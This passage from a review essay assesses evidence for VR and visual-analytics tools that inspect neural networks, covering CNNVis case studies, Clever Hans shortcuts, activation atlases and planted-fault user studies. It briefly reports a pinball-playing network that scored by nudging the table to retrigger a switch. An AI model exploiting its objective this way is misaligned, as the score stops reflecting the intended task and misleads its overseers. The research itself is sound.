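The graphics card still has to colour the panels. DeepVisionVR reduces this work for distant panels with mipmaps, a series of smaller copies of each picture, each half as wide and half as high as the one before. If a 112 × 112 map covers only 7 × 7 pixels of the user's view, the card can read a copy with 49 values instead of the original 12,544. Together, the copies add only about a third (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) to the storage each picture needs.

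The program colours each pixel by looking up the activation, without calculating light or shadow. Negative activations are blue, zero is black and positive activations are white. The program draws the images for both eyes in a single pass through the scene.

Finally, a separate program runs the network, on another computer if necessary, and sends the results to the program that draws the scene. The network runs again only when the user inserts a new image, so walking around only requires redrawing the scene. With these measures, Linse and colleagues displayed every layer of ResNet50 on a GTX 1080, an older consumer graphics card.

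This approach saves effort partly by leaving out the connections between individual units. Lines on the floor show which layer feeds which, and each panel shows where a filter responds. A user can see that a filter in a late layer is active, but not which earlier filters activated it.

### What the evaluations measured

| System | Who used it | Task | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanHorn and colleagues | Unspecified users, no formal study | Build an image classifier | None | Performance of example networks |
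| Meissler and colleagues | 14 computer scientists | Explore freely | None | Their own ratings |
| DeepVisionVR | Its developers | Compare normally and badly trained networks | None between displays | Developers' interpretation |
| VR-ML | Its developer | Worked scenarios | Screenshot of a desktop tool | None |

*Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks with Virtual Reality* (Meissler, Wohlan and Hochgeschwender, 2019), a shorter account of the study, reports that most of the 14 computer scientists who took part knew little or nothing about convolutional networks. They read an introduction and then spent about ten minutes in the headset with no set task. Afterwards they called the experience fun and exciting, rated the system well for clarity and ease of movement, and rated their own knowledge higher than before. Nobody tested what they had learned or asked them to find anything wrong with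 a network. Half of them thought the visualization could also work as a desktop application.

The study therefore gives some evidence of enjoyment and ease of use, weak evidence of learning, and no evidence of fault-finding. The longer paper overstates the results when it says they definitely show that virtual reality does not distract people from learning, because a desktop group could have learned more in the same time. The paper itself cites an experiment by Makransky, Terkildsen and Mayer in which users of a science lab simulation felt more present in immersive virtual reality but learned less.

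Meissler and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have learned simply because they spent time on the topic, and they proposed a comparison with a desktop version. Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter are less cautious. Their 2023 review of 18 papers, *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality*, cites this study among others for the claim that virtual reality "has proven effective" for understanding complex AI systems.

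Many users of VanHorn and colleagues' system were unsure what problem they were solving, even after watching a video that explained the controls and the subject. A user can move blocks around easily and raise the accuracy score without understanding what the network classifies.

Experts who reviewed the Aachen tool in a research setting considered it helpful. Bellgardt's doctoral thesis, *Increasing immersion in machine learning pipelines for mechanical engineering* (2025), presents several more immersive tools and reports indications that they benefit users. Bellgardt also says that research on how immersion affects the visualization of abstract data is lacking.

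Linse and colleagues came closest to studying faults. They trained some networks normally, some on shuffled labels, and some on a mixture in which each correctly labeled image came with nine noisy, randomly labeled copies. In the last convolutional layer, the active filters of the normal networks responded over broad areas of the image, while the activation maps of the other networks were full of fine local detail. The researchers concluded that networks memorize images through fine patterns and particular arrangements of pixels.

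The developers already knew which network had which fault, so they didn't have to find any. The finding also doesn't depend on the headset, because the paper prints the feature maps as flat pictures. It prints them alongside images generated to activate particular filters strongly, and advises readers to zoom in on the generated images on a screen.

Virtual reality tools for inspecting neural networks have had little testing. Joos, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments*, found 59 papers with user studies, published up to November 2024. None was about neural networks, although four of the 87 applications they reviewed displayed them. Their survey covers only node-link diagrams, so it would leave out designs like DeepVisionVR. Oberhauser, writing in 2025 or later, leaves an empirical study to future work. Gu and colleagues propose comparing a headset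 group with a desktop group, or having the same people use both with different material, but they plan to measure learning and engagement rather than how well people find faults.

### Tracing paths in simpler graphs

Controlled experiments on abstract graphs provide better evidence that depth can help. In a path-tracing task, participants see a tangle of points and lines and work out how certain points are connected. The task has a correct answer, so researchers can count errors.

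Joos and colleagues summarise many of these experiments. In one, by Colin Ware and Peter Mitchell, participants traced paths with 90% accuracy in graphs of 1,000 points when they had both movement and a separate image for each eye. On a flat display, they reached the same accuracy only with graphs of 33 points. Earlier experiments by Ware and others found a smaller benefit, in which people could understand graphs about three times as large. A more recent study by McGuffin and colleagues found fewer errors in virtual reality than in 2D, and no significant difference between virtual reality and physical models.

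In Ware's experiments, movement helped more than showing each eye a separate image, and a user can also rotate a 3D graph on an ordinary monitor. Belcher and colleagues found that rotating a graph by hand helped people analyse its links, while separate images alone gave no advantage over a desktop display. A study that compares a headset only with a fixed flat drawing therefore can't show whether users would get the same benefit from rotating the graph with a mouse.

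Results for other tasks are mixed. Greffard and colleagues asked people to find groups of closely connected points. Depth improved accuracy for complicated graphs, but people were faster with 2D for simple ones. Kotlarek and colleagues found that virtual reality helped people interpret a graph's structure, while 2D was better for remembering where things were. Ask and colleagues studied a cybersecurity task and found that people using augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the real world, understood the situation better, but those using 2D were better at recognising the network's structure.

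Enjoyment is a poor guide to performance in these experiments. Li and Wang compared a 2D graph with an augmented-reality version on a mobile device. People were slower and less accurate with the augmented version but found it more exciting and motivating. Stanko and Kriglstein got a similar result with a game that teaches a shortest-path algorithm. The augmented versions were more engaging but less effective for understanding. The good ratings that Meissler and colleagues collected therefore don't show whether people learned better or worse.

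### From a thousand points to millions of units

The graphs in these experiments were small, with a median of 120 points and a maximum of 7,885 across the studies that reported a number. Density also matters. Ware and Mitchell later found that errors increased in proportion to the number of lines minus the number of points. This difference is −1 in a tree-shaped graph with 1,000 points. The largest neural network in Oberhauser's scenarios has only 982 units, but if its layers are fully connected, it has 83,500 connections, for a difference of 82,518.

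VR-ML handles this density by showing only the connections of the unit the user selects. This makes the connections readable, but it would also work on a flat screen. If users did well with this view, the filter could explain more of their success than the headset.

The task itself also changes. In a fully connected network there is always a path, so asking whether one exists is pointless. In Oberhauser's network, there are

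100 × 200 × 25 × 100 × 200 × 100 × 50 × 200 = 10¹⁶

paths from any one input to any one output. The useful question is which of them carried the influence that determined the answer, and seeing the lines more clearly doesn't answer that. The user needs numbers, such as the contributions in an attribution graph, and interventions to check them.

The experimental results may apply better to graphs that a program has already simplified. An attribution graph with 55 or 236 nodes is within the tested range, and its user needs to trace paths. The same is true of an architecture diagram with many branches, where each node is a whole layer. A headset might help people follow these paths more accurately, though it couldn't show whether the attribution graph describes the original model correctly.

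### What immersion costs

Depth can separate the parts of a network, but it can also hide them. Gu and colleagues found that their learners couldn't see all the layers and connections at once. Layers that face the learner cover the connections between them, and turning the layers edge-on reveals the connections but makes the layers hard to read. Making objects transparent is only a partial solution. In a study of layered graphs by AlTarawneh and colleagues, transparency made people faster but less accurate.

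Moving around in virtual reality takes time. Ablett and colleagues compared a laptop with an augmented-reality headset combined with a high-resolution display, and people navigated faster and made fewer errors on the laptop. Distant layers are also harder to compare, because a user who walks from an early layer to a late one has to remember the first while looking at the second. Linked views on a monitor can show both side by side. DeepVisionVR reduces the problem by letting users move and resize layers, but arranging them is extra work.

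Fine detail and text are also difficult to work with in a headset. Linse and colleagues added a magnifying glass because the headset's limited resolution made images hard to inspect. Typing with a virtual laser pointer is slow, so Oberhauser's scenarios rely on buttons and menus. Gu and colleagues suggest using speech or a real keyboard that the wearer can see through the headset's cameras. An ordinary monitor remains more convenient for a developer who needs to read code, error messages and exact activation values.

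Virtual reality also makes some people feel sick, according to Korkut and Surer (2022) in *Visualization in virtual reality*, because their eyes signal movement that their body does not make. Gu and colleagues seat their users and keep the real room visible to reduce the discomfort. This allows longer sessions but gives up most of the walking that is supposed to make immersion useful. Many systems also go out of use quickly. Joos and colleagues could find working links to the code for only 17 of the 87 applications, and many of the headset applications were tied to outdated devices.

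### A test that could settle the question

DeepVisionVR could be used for the missing experiment comparing a headset with a monitor, because it also works with a mouse and keyboard. One group could explore the networks in a headset and another could explore the same 3D scene on a monitor, with equal training and time. A third group could use a flat gallery of the same feature maps, to show whether the 3D scene itself helps.

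Linse and colleagues have trained networks that would suit such a test. On lung scans, the networks that learned from noisy, wrongly labeled copies scored 97% and 99%, while normally trained networks with the same architectures scored 96% and 97%. Accuracy would not reveal the bad training data, so participants would have to inspect the networks. They would need to see several networks of each kind, without being told which was which, and identify those that had learned from bad data. The researchers would record correct answers, false alarms and the time taken.

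## What do the toolmakers' own case studies prove?

Few visual analytics tools have been tested in experiments like the one DeepVisionVR would allow, in which separate groups look for the same known faults. Toolmakers usually publish case studies instead, in which they or a few experts use the tool and describe what they found. A case study can prove that a tool led someone to a conclusion. To find out whether the conclusion is true, someone has to act on it and report the result, and most published studies don't include that step.

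### Scenarios, case studies, interviews and experiments

In a usage scenario, the toolmakers describe how someone could use the tool, often with an invented user such as Leon, who classified sketches with REMAP. The scenario shows that the tool can display a pattern from which a user could draw a conclusion. It can't show that a user who didn't already know the conclusion would reach it.

In an expert case study, a practitioner uses the tool, preferably on their own problem, as the three Facebook engineers did with ActiVis. This shows that someone other than the toolmakers can use the tool and get ideas from it. But these studies don't compare the tool with anything else, so the same person might have had the same ideas using ordinary charts.

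Interviews can show what people think of a tool, including what confuses them and whether they would use it again. They don't measure whether the tool helped, even when people believe it did.

In a controlled experiment, comparable people do the same task with and without the tool, and researchers compare their performance. Only this method can show that the tool caused an improvement, and the result applies only to the kinds of people and tasks tested.

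*In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the methods in 30 papers from the 2021 IEEE VIS conference. Some papers used more than one.

| Method | Papers, of 30 | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Observing real users, including expert case studies | 22 | 4.7 |
| Usage scenario | 12 | – |
| Demonstrating the tool and asking for opinions | 5 | 5.6 |
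| Testing the underlying algorithm | 5 | – |
| Controlled experiment | 3 | 18.0 |

Authors do not always label their evaluations accurately, and several of the papers presented usage scenarios as case studies. In the five demonstrations, experts gave opinions on a tool they had not used for any analysis. Only one of the observational studies and one of the experiments measured how well people performed a task.

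Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, found a similar pattern over a longer period, in 230 articles on visual analytics systems that appeared at the three main visualization conferences from 2007 to 2021. About 48% used case studies, 32% used interviews, and less than 7% (at most 16 articles) used experiments. The count covers visual analytics in general, so it doesn't give the shares for neural network tools.

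*A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2021) covers only systems that involve machine learning. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues found qualitative evaluations in 90% of the papers and quantitative measurements of users in 37%. They excluded papers without user evaluations, so both shares would probably be lower among all papers on such systems. The quantitative measurements can include ratings, which don't require a task with a correct answer.

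### What happened after the insight

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined what people did with the insights they gained from tools for machine learning. They started with 414 papers, 259 from an earlier survey and 155 from a keyword search. They kept those that presented an interactive tool, stated its design goals, explained how a person could use it to change a model, and included some evaluation. This left 76 papers, and they analysed 52 of them, spending two or three hours on each. The 52 include the papers on ActiVis, REMAP, NAS-Navigator, VisLRPDesigner and DeepEyes, and some on other kinds of model, such as decision trees.

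All 52 papers contain a scenario or case study in which someone draws a conclusion from the visualizations. In 27 of them, someone then takes at least one action, such as correcting labels or removing filters. An expert does this in 15 papers, and the authors do it in their own examples in the other 12. Another 15 papers only describe an action that someone could take, and the remaining ten describe none.

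Nineteen papers described or measured the effect of an action, usually as a change in accuracy. At least eight of the 27 papers therefore report a change to a model or its data but not what the change achieved. These numbers are more striking because Subramonyam and Hullman had chosen papers that promised to help people change models.

Even the 19 papers may not contain confirmed diagnoses, because accuracy can rise after a change for reasons unrelated to the pattern that prompted it.

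Xing and colleagues found that 60.3% of papers reported concrete actions in the tool, 12.5% reported actions people took outside it, for example by writing code, and 12% only envisioned an action. They conclude that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. The survey can't support that conclusion, because they recorded what people did but not whether it helped.

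Subramonyam and Hullman identify two habits that make a tool more likely to succeed in a published case study than in ordinary use. One is using datasets that researchers have studied for years. Nine papers used the photograph collection ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 and six used the handwritten digits of MNIST. Toolmakers therefore often show that their tool makes a known pattern visible. This is a reasonable check that the tool works, but it doesn't show that a user would notice a pattern nobody had described before.

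Toolmakers also tend to have the same few experts specify a tool and then judge it, as with REMAP's four builders. An expert who has spent months asking for features will understand them better than a newcomer, and may also want the project to succeed. In three of the 52 papers, the authors themselves served as experts in setting the tool's requirements.

Most papers present between one and three successful cases. Subramonyam and Hullman compare this to an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not how often it happens. Suppose that a tool leads to a useful discovery in one problem out of ten, and that its makers try 20 problems. The chance of at least one success is

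1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Makers who try an unreliable tool on enough problems will probably have a good case to publish, and readers won't be able to distinguish their tool from one that succeeds nine times out of ten. To judge the success rate, readers need to know how many problems the makers tried. Subramonyam and Hullman found that authors generally don't say how they chose their cases. In the one exception they mention, the authors said they had explored many possible analyses before choosing which to present.

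### The defence of case studies

Many toolmakers know these objections from reviews of their own papers. Wu and colleagues asked 24 researchers what criticisms their systems had received from reviewers, sorted the 257 answers into 36 types, and asked 17 researchers how to respond. The 17 said that controlled comparisons are often lacking because a fair one is impossible. They explained that in many fields no other tool does the same job, and if one does, its code may not be available. There are also few standard datasets and tasks with known answers, and it is unclear what task would be fair to two tools built for different purposes.

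Zhang adds that tools are hard to evaluate because experts can compare AI models in different ways. They might examine the models one at a time, or compare all of them on one property before moving on to the next. They may also disagree about which properties matter and when the comparison is finished. If researchers let experts work in their own way, differences between people can hide a difference between tools. If researchers impose a fixed procedure, some experts may fail only because they don't normally work that way.

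Few people are also qualified to test a tool made for specialists. Suppose researchers have six experts and randomly give three of them the new tool and three an old one. All three with the new tool find a fault, and none of the others do. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, so if the same three people would have succeeded with either tool, the chance that they were all given the new one is 1 in 20, and any weaker result would be unconvincing.

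Case studies are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. Researchers can watch an expert work on a real problem for as long as it takes, and they may learn things that no experiment would have measured. In the REMAP study, for example, random variations turned out to be too crude for some of the model builders' questions. An experiment that only counted correct answers might have shown that people did badly, but not why.

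This is a good defence of using case studies to improve a tool, but a weaker one of using them to show that it works. The shortage of experts matters less if each expert uses both tools on different networks, with the order and pairing varied. If the tools were equally good, each expert would be equally likely to do better with either, so the chance that all six would do better with the new tool would be 1 in 64. Schoop and colleagues used this kind of design to test UMLAUT with 15 developers.

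Researchers can also test parts of a tool when testing the whole is impractical. Zhang recommends this as a compromise, and some researchers interviewed by Wu and colleagues suggested removing one component at a time or comparing the finished tool with an early prototype. *Model Literacy* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such limited tests can give clear answers, even without a rival tool or experts. In the study, 47 university students saw static scatterplots of wine samples made with two common projection methods, PCA and t-SNE. For each method, they answered five questions about how it works and ten that required conclusions from its plots. Students who understood a method better also drew more correct conclusions, especially with PCA. This doesn't prove that their knowledge caused the better answers, because strong students may do well on both kinds of question.

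A usage scenario, in which an invented user explores a standard dataset, lacks both the realism of a case study and the control of an experiment. Two of the researchers Wu and colleagues interviewed said that usage scenarios are not evaluation at all. Wu and colleagues also concede that expert opinions can be biased, and that authors may report only the favourable ones.

More importantly, the defence applies only to experiments on people. Researchers can also check a diagnosis by experimenting on the network. They can retrain it, edit its input or switch off some of its units, all without a control group of experts. The difficulty of comparing tools therefore explains why controlled experiments are rare, but not why 33 of the 52 papers do not report any effect of what people did with their insights.

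### A network that stopped learning

CNNVis is one of the best-known tools to have produced a diagnosis that somebody acted on. Liu, Shi and colleagues developed it over twelve months with six deep learning researchers, three of whom co-authored the paper, *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The tool groups units with similar activations and shows image patches that strongly activate them. It draws the connections between groups as bundles of curves, green for positive weights and red for negative.

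One of the six, whom the paper calls E3, had contributed a network with ten convolutional layers that misclassified 11.33% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When E3 switched the network's loss function to hinge loss, training got stuck at a loss of about 2.0. E3 printed all kinds of debugging information but eventually gave up.

E3 first used CNNVis to colour the connections by how much their weights were changing, and saw little change except in the two layers nearest the output. E3 then coloured the connections by the weights themselves and saw that most were negative. Many units had zero activation for every class of image, and the share of such units grew from early to later layers.

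These observations are consistent with each other. Each layer receives the output of ReLU functions, which is never negative. If a unit's weights are negative, the weighted sum of its inputs is negative too, and unless the constant outweighs that sum, the unit's ReLU outputs zero. With inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of −0.5 and −0.3, for example, the sum is −1.1 and the activation is 0. A small change to the weights leaves the activation at 0, so the gradient is also zero and training doesn't update the weights.

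E3 added batch normalisation before each ReLU, which shifts and rescales a unit's sums across a batch to centre them near zero. If three examples give sums of −1.1, −0.5 and −0.2, subtracting their average of −0.6 gives −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Two of the three are now positive, so the unit can learn from them. The new network trained successfully and had an error rate of 9.43%.

The pictures established the immediate problem, since anyone can check the stored weights and activations, and the arithmetic explains why units in this state don't learn. But they didn't establish why so many weights had become negative. For example, the new loss function might have produced very large gradients early in training, so that a few oversized updates pushed the weights below zero. In that case, a lower learning rate might have been enough to fix the problem.

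The successful run doesn't show that E3's diagnosis was right, because batch normalisation improves the training of many networks that don't have the problem E3 described. The new network even had a lower error rate than the original one, which had never got stuck. Liu and colleagues don't report a run with the original loss function and batch normalisation. If that network also had an error rate of about 9.4%, the improvement over 11.33% would have nothing to do with the diagnosis. They could also have counted the inactive units in the repaired network. A large drop in that count would have supported E3's explanation more directly than the error rate did.

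CNNVis helped E3 notice a pattern in numbers E3 already had access to, even though the cause remains uncertain. But E3 belonged to the team that had shaped CNNVis for a year, so another developer might not have found the pattern as quickly.

### Redundant layers that nobody removed

Another expert, E2, used CNNVis to compare versions of the same network. A version with 20 convolutional layers had an error rate of 14.77%, more than three percentage points higher than the original's. E2 saw several consecutive layers in which almost all the weights were positive. Positive weights and non-negative inputs give positive sums, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Such layers therefore act almost like a single linear layer, and E2 concluded that they were redundant.

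The reasoning is sound but limited, and the case study omits the obvious test of removing those layers and retraining. The closest substitute is the original network, which has half as many convolutional layers and performs better, so the task doesn't need 20 of them. But the two networks differ by ten layers, so comparing them can't show that the layers E2 picked out were the dispensable ones, or that they caused the higher error.

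E2 also examined a version with four times as many units in each layer. Its loss was 0.04 on the training images and 0.51 on the test images, a clear sign of overfitting. Several units in an early layer responded to the same image patches, and a closer look showed that their activations were very similar. Liu and colleagues write that this "verified" that the layer had redundant neurons, but they only compared one picture of the activations with another. The missing test was to remove similar units and measure the accuracy again, as Garcia and colleagues did in their own tool with filters that had similar activation maps.

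The weakest conclusion concerns a shallower version with seven convolutional layers, whose error rate was 11.94%, only 0.6 points above the original's. E2 found more groups of units that mixed similar classes, such as cars and trucks, and took this as a sign that a network without enough depth can't tell them apart. With only one training run for each network, the gap could be due to the random seeds. An expert can usually find a visible difference between two networks, and that difference may seem to explain an accuracy gap that would disappear in the next run.

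### The horse and the source tag

The most famous find of this kind came from attribution maps rather than an interactive tool, and the model was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. Such a classifier summarises local patterns in an image with statistics called Fisher vectors. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.45% for the classifier and 81.60% for the network, so their scores did not reveal a problem.

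In the attribution maps, the important pixels for the network lay on the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier lay in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small tag naming their source. This suggested that the classifier was recognising horses by the tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this without relying on the maps. They looked through the photographs and found the tag on about a fifth of those with horses, which confirmed a fault in the data that had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a sports car changed the classifier's answer to "horse".

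The two edits are more convincing together than either would be alone. Cutting out the tag might have damaged the image in a way that caused the classifier to fail, but that wouldn't explain why adding the tag to a picture of a car made the classifier label it a horse. The edits do not show that the classifier used only the tag. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, and other maps highlighted riders, hurdles and other equipment. To test whether the classifier also relied on hurdles, researchers would have to make the same two edits with a hurdle.

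*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a neural network trained to separate the same PASCAL VOC horses from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its heatmaps highlighted the tag in some pictures, as well as bars, grids and fences. These maps suggest that the network had learned to use the tag, but only an edit like those Lapuschkin and colleagues made could confirm it. Their own neural network probably avoided relying on the tag because it was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs.

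That network had a different fault, which people missed when they looked through the attribution maps for all 20 classes. The network needs square images, so the researchers had filled the space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. This usually produced a plain blue border around aeroplanes. A program called SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps, found a group of aeroplane photographs in which the border was important. When the researchers then filled the space differently, the network's output changed strongly.

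This confirmed that the network was using the border. The case is also evidence against relying on visual inspection alone, since the researchers already had the maps but found the fault only after a program had sorted them. SpRAy grouped the maps, but a person still had to decide that a blue border was a bad reason to recognise an aeroplane.

Sometimes watching a network's behavior is enough to confirm a suspicion. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a pinball video game extremely well. Its attribution maps assigned almost no relevance to the flippers. Recordings of its games showed that the network instead moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and then kept nudging the table so that the ball triggered the switch repeatedly. Anyone could see this in the recordings without the maps, but the researchers knew what to look for because of them.

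Faults in data are even easier to verify. A user of ChannelExplorer, a tool from 2025, found tigers labeled "tiger cat", an error that can be confirmed just by looking at the photographs. Such findings are among the best-supported in the literature, although they reveal little about how the network works.

### Baseballs and sharks

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, went further by using a picture to predict a classifier's mistakes before they had seen them. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each. They projected these activations onto two dimensions, divided the projection into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. For each cell, they then generated an image that would produce roughly the same average. Readers can explore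 the resulting atlas in a browser, where it has regions for things such as fur, water and fruit. Each cell is labelled with the class it most supports.

A variant of the atlas compares two classes by arranging the cells according to which of the two they favour. Three comparisons suggested odd associations:

| Classes compared | What the atlas suggested | Pasted picture |
|---|---|---|
| Grey whale and great white shark | The pattern for a shark's teeth and pink mouth also responds to the red stitching on a baseball | Baseball |
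| Snorkel and scuba diver | The pattern for an air tank also responds to steam locomotives | Object resembling a steam locomotive |
| Frying pan and wok | Noodles favour "wok" | Noodles |

The researchers tested these ideas by pasting a picture into a photograph of the first class to see whether the network would switch to the second. With a small baseball added, the network classified a grey whale as a great white shark. With a larger one, it answered "baseball". The noodles had less effect on the frying pan, and their cells in the atlas had also been closer to the middle, between the two classes.

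Single examples are easy to select, so the researchers also tested sets of ten pasted pictures on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class. The network's answer switched to the class they had predicted in about two in five photographs, and in about one in two when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph. The second figure is less informative because trying several versions on each photograph gives more chances of success.

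The researchers also pasted in patches of random noise as a control, because any patch can hide part of the whale, and that alone might lower the score for the correct answer. They could also have tested other everyday objects, such as a teapot or a tennis ball. If many of these also turned whales into sharks, the atlas would deserve less credit for picking out the baseball.

Anyone who has seen a wok could guess, without looking at an atlas, that noodles would make the network favour "wok". The success of the baseball prediction is much better evidence that the atlas showed something real about the network, because hardly anyone would have guessed that a baseball would make it answer "shark".

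The evidence for the atlas still comes from selected cases. Carter and colleagues say that comparing two classes doesn't always reveal pictures that fool the network when pasted in, that some patterns in the atlas may have no effect when pasted in, and that they tested only one network. They don't report how many ideas they tried before choosing their examples. They also say that pictures computed specifically to fool a network work far more reliably. The atlas was useful because it suggested possible mistakes that nobody had thought to look for, and pasting in pictures then showed which of them the network actually made.

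The test supports the prediction more strongly than the explanation. The researchers suggest that the network uses one detector for both baseball stitching and sharks' mouths. But the same mistake could occur if separate groups of units responded to the two and both raised the score for "great white shark". To tell these apart, they could suppress the activation pattern from that part of the atlas while the network classified ordinary photographs of sharks and baseballs. A shared detector would be the better explanation if the network became worse at recognising both, and if suppressing other equally strong patterns reduced accuracy less.

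## Do users find faults that researchers have planted?

To measure how often a tool leads people to a true diagnosis, researchers plant a known fault in a network and ask people who don't know about it to judge the network. Case studies can't measure this, because nobody knows how many faults the network had. People usually notice a planted fault when the network's answers are plainly wrong, but they do so much less reliably when the answers look right and the fault shows only in a picture. Most of the experiments used static pictures, so they test what a tool displays more than what a user can do with it.

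### Why plant a fault?

Researchers who plant a fault, as in the UMLAUT experiment, know what users should find, but only if the fault is actually present. If researchers add a hospital's tag to every X-ray in one class, the network may still learn to ignore the tag. They therefore need to test the trained network, for example by adding the tag to other X-rays and counting how often the network's answer changes.

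Researchers also need sound networks. Imagine a user who judges ten faulty networks and ten sound ones, and calls eight of each faulty. The user has caught 80% of the faults but can't tell the two groups apart. A simple measure that accounts for this is

discrimination = share of faulty networks flagged − share of sound networks flagged

which in this case is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

The difficulty of finding a planted fault also depends on what researchers tell users. A user who is told that the network may rely on a hospital tag can find an X-ray with a tag and check whether the attribution map highlights it. If users are told only that something may be wrong, they have to think of the tag themselves, and may never open an X-ray that has one. Success on the easier task shows that a tool can help confirm a suspicion, but a developer who doesn't know what is wrong faces the harder task.

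### Birds in the sky, dogs in the bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in the training data, weights and test images, then examined how these faults affected the maps from 15 attribution methods.

For the first data fault, the researchers trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the background, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen attribution methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

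In a second comparison, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, including the two that had done so badly in the first. For this comparison, the researchers weighted the ideal map by each method's own scores for the empty background, which made it easier to match. Most of the methods did highlight the background, but for those two the evidence depends on which comparison is used.

The second data fault was wrong labels on 10% of the training images. For a given image, the researchers compared the map from a network that had learned the wrong label with the map from one that had learned the right label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a user who inspected the map would be unlikely to notice the wrong label.

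Researchers planted a fault in a trained image classifier by replacing its weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards. One family of methods, which changes the rules for passing scores back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even after the later layers were random.

For the last fault, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on something else, such as handwritten digits. Many of the resulting heatmaps looked like those from a network trained on clothing. The similarity was 0.57 to 0.70 for the plain gradient method, which scores each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the answer. Yet the method's pixel rankings were almost unrelated between the networks. A program that compared the rankings would have detected a difference that a person looking at the heatmaps could easily miss.

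### What 54 testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and static attribution maps. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, and gave a reason. The maps came from the plain gradient method or one of two refinements, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a baseline image and the real one.

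| Network | Median, gradient | Median, SmoothGrad | Median, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Participants also rejected a network with a random last layer and one that had to classify breeds missing from its training. For these two networks and the one with wrong labels, they mainly cited wrong predictions and rarely the maps.

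The background fault was the main test of the maps. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, so they had read it correctly. Their ratings of the network still varied widely, and some recommended it despite noticing something odd.

Every participant saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether the maps helped. The choice of dogs may also have encouraged people to rely on the predictions, because many people can recognise a wrong breed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about.

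### When nobody mentions the shortcut

The follow-up study added a group without explanations and varied what participants knew. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each faulty network, one class went with a meaningless signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They measured each network's reliance on the signal by adding it to images that the network had put in other classes:

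reliance = images that switch to the linked class / all images tested

If a network's prediction changes for 180 of 200 X-rays when the tag appears, its reliance on the tag is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if its reliance was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1.

When an image contained the tag, the attribution maps usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of the sound network, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A user who knew about the tag could therefore have wrongly concluded that this network relied on it.

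On X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave fairly different maps for the faulty and the sound network, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. This difference is little help in practice, because a user who has only the faulty network can't make the comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. With the blurred background, the methods performed poorly even when the signal was present.

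The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that estimates how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user included them among the concepts, but did not detect the blur. If the user tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for the faulty and sound networks looked alike.

For the user study, they recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading signals and gave the other no warning. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a list of influential training images or only the network's predictions, then rated the network from 1 to 5 as before. The table gives the median ratings.

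| Shown to participants | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty network. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests that people doubted the network but not that they identified the fault. People who saw influential training images gave every network a 3, so their caution was unrelated to the fault.

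Only the group that had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, and even that group rated the sound network just one point higher. People who received the warning but saw only predictions rated the faulty network higher than the sound one.

### Simulated users

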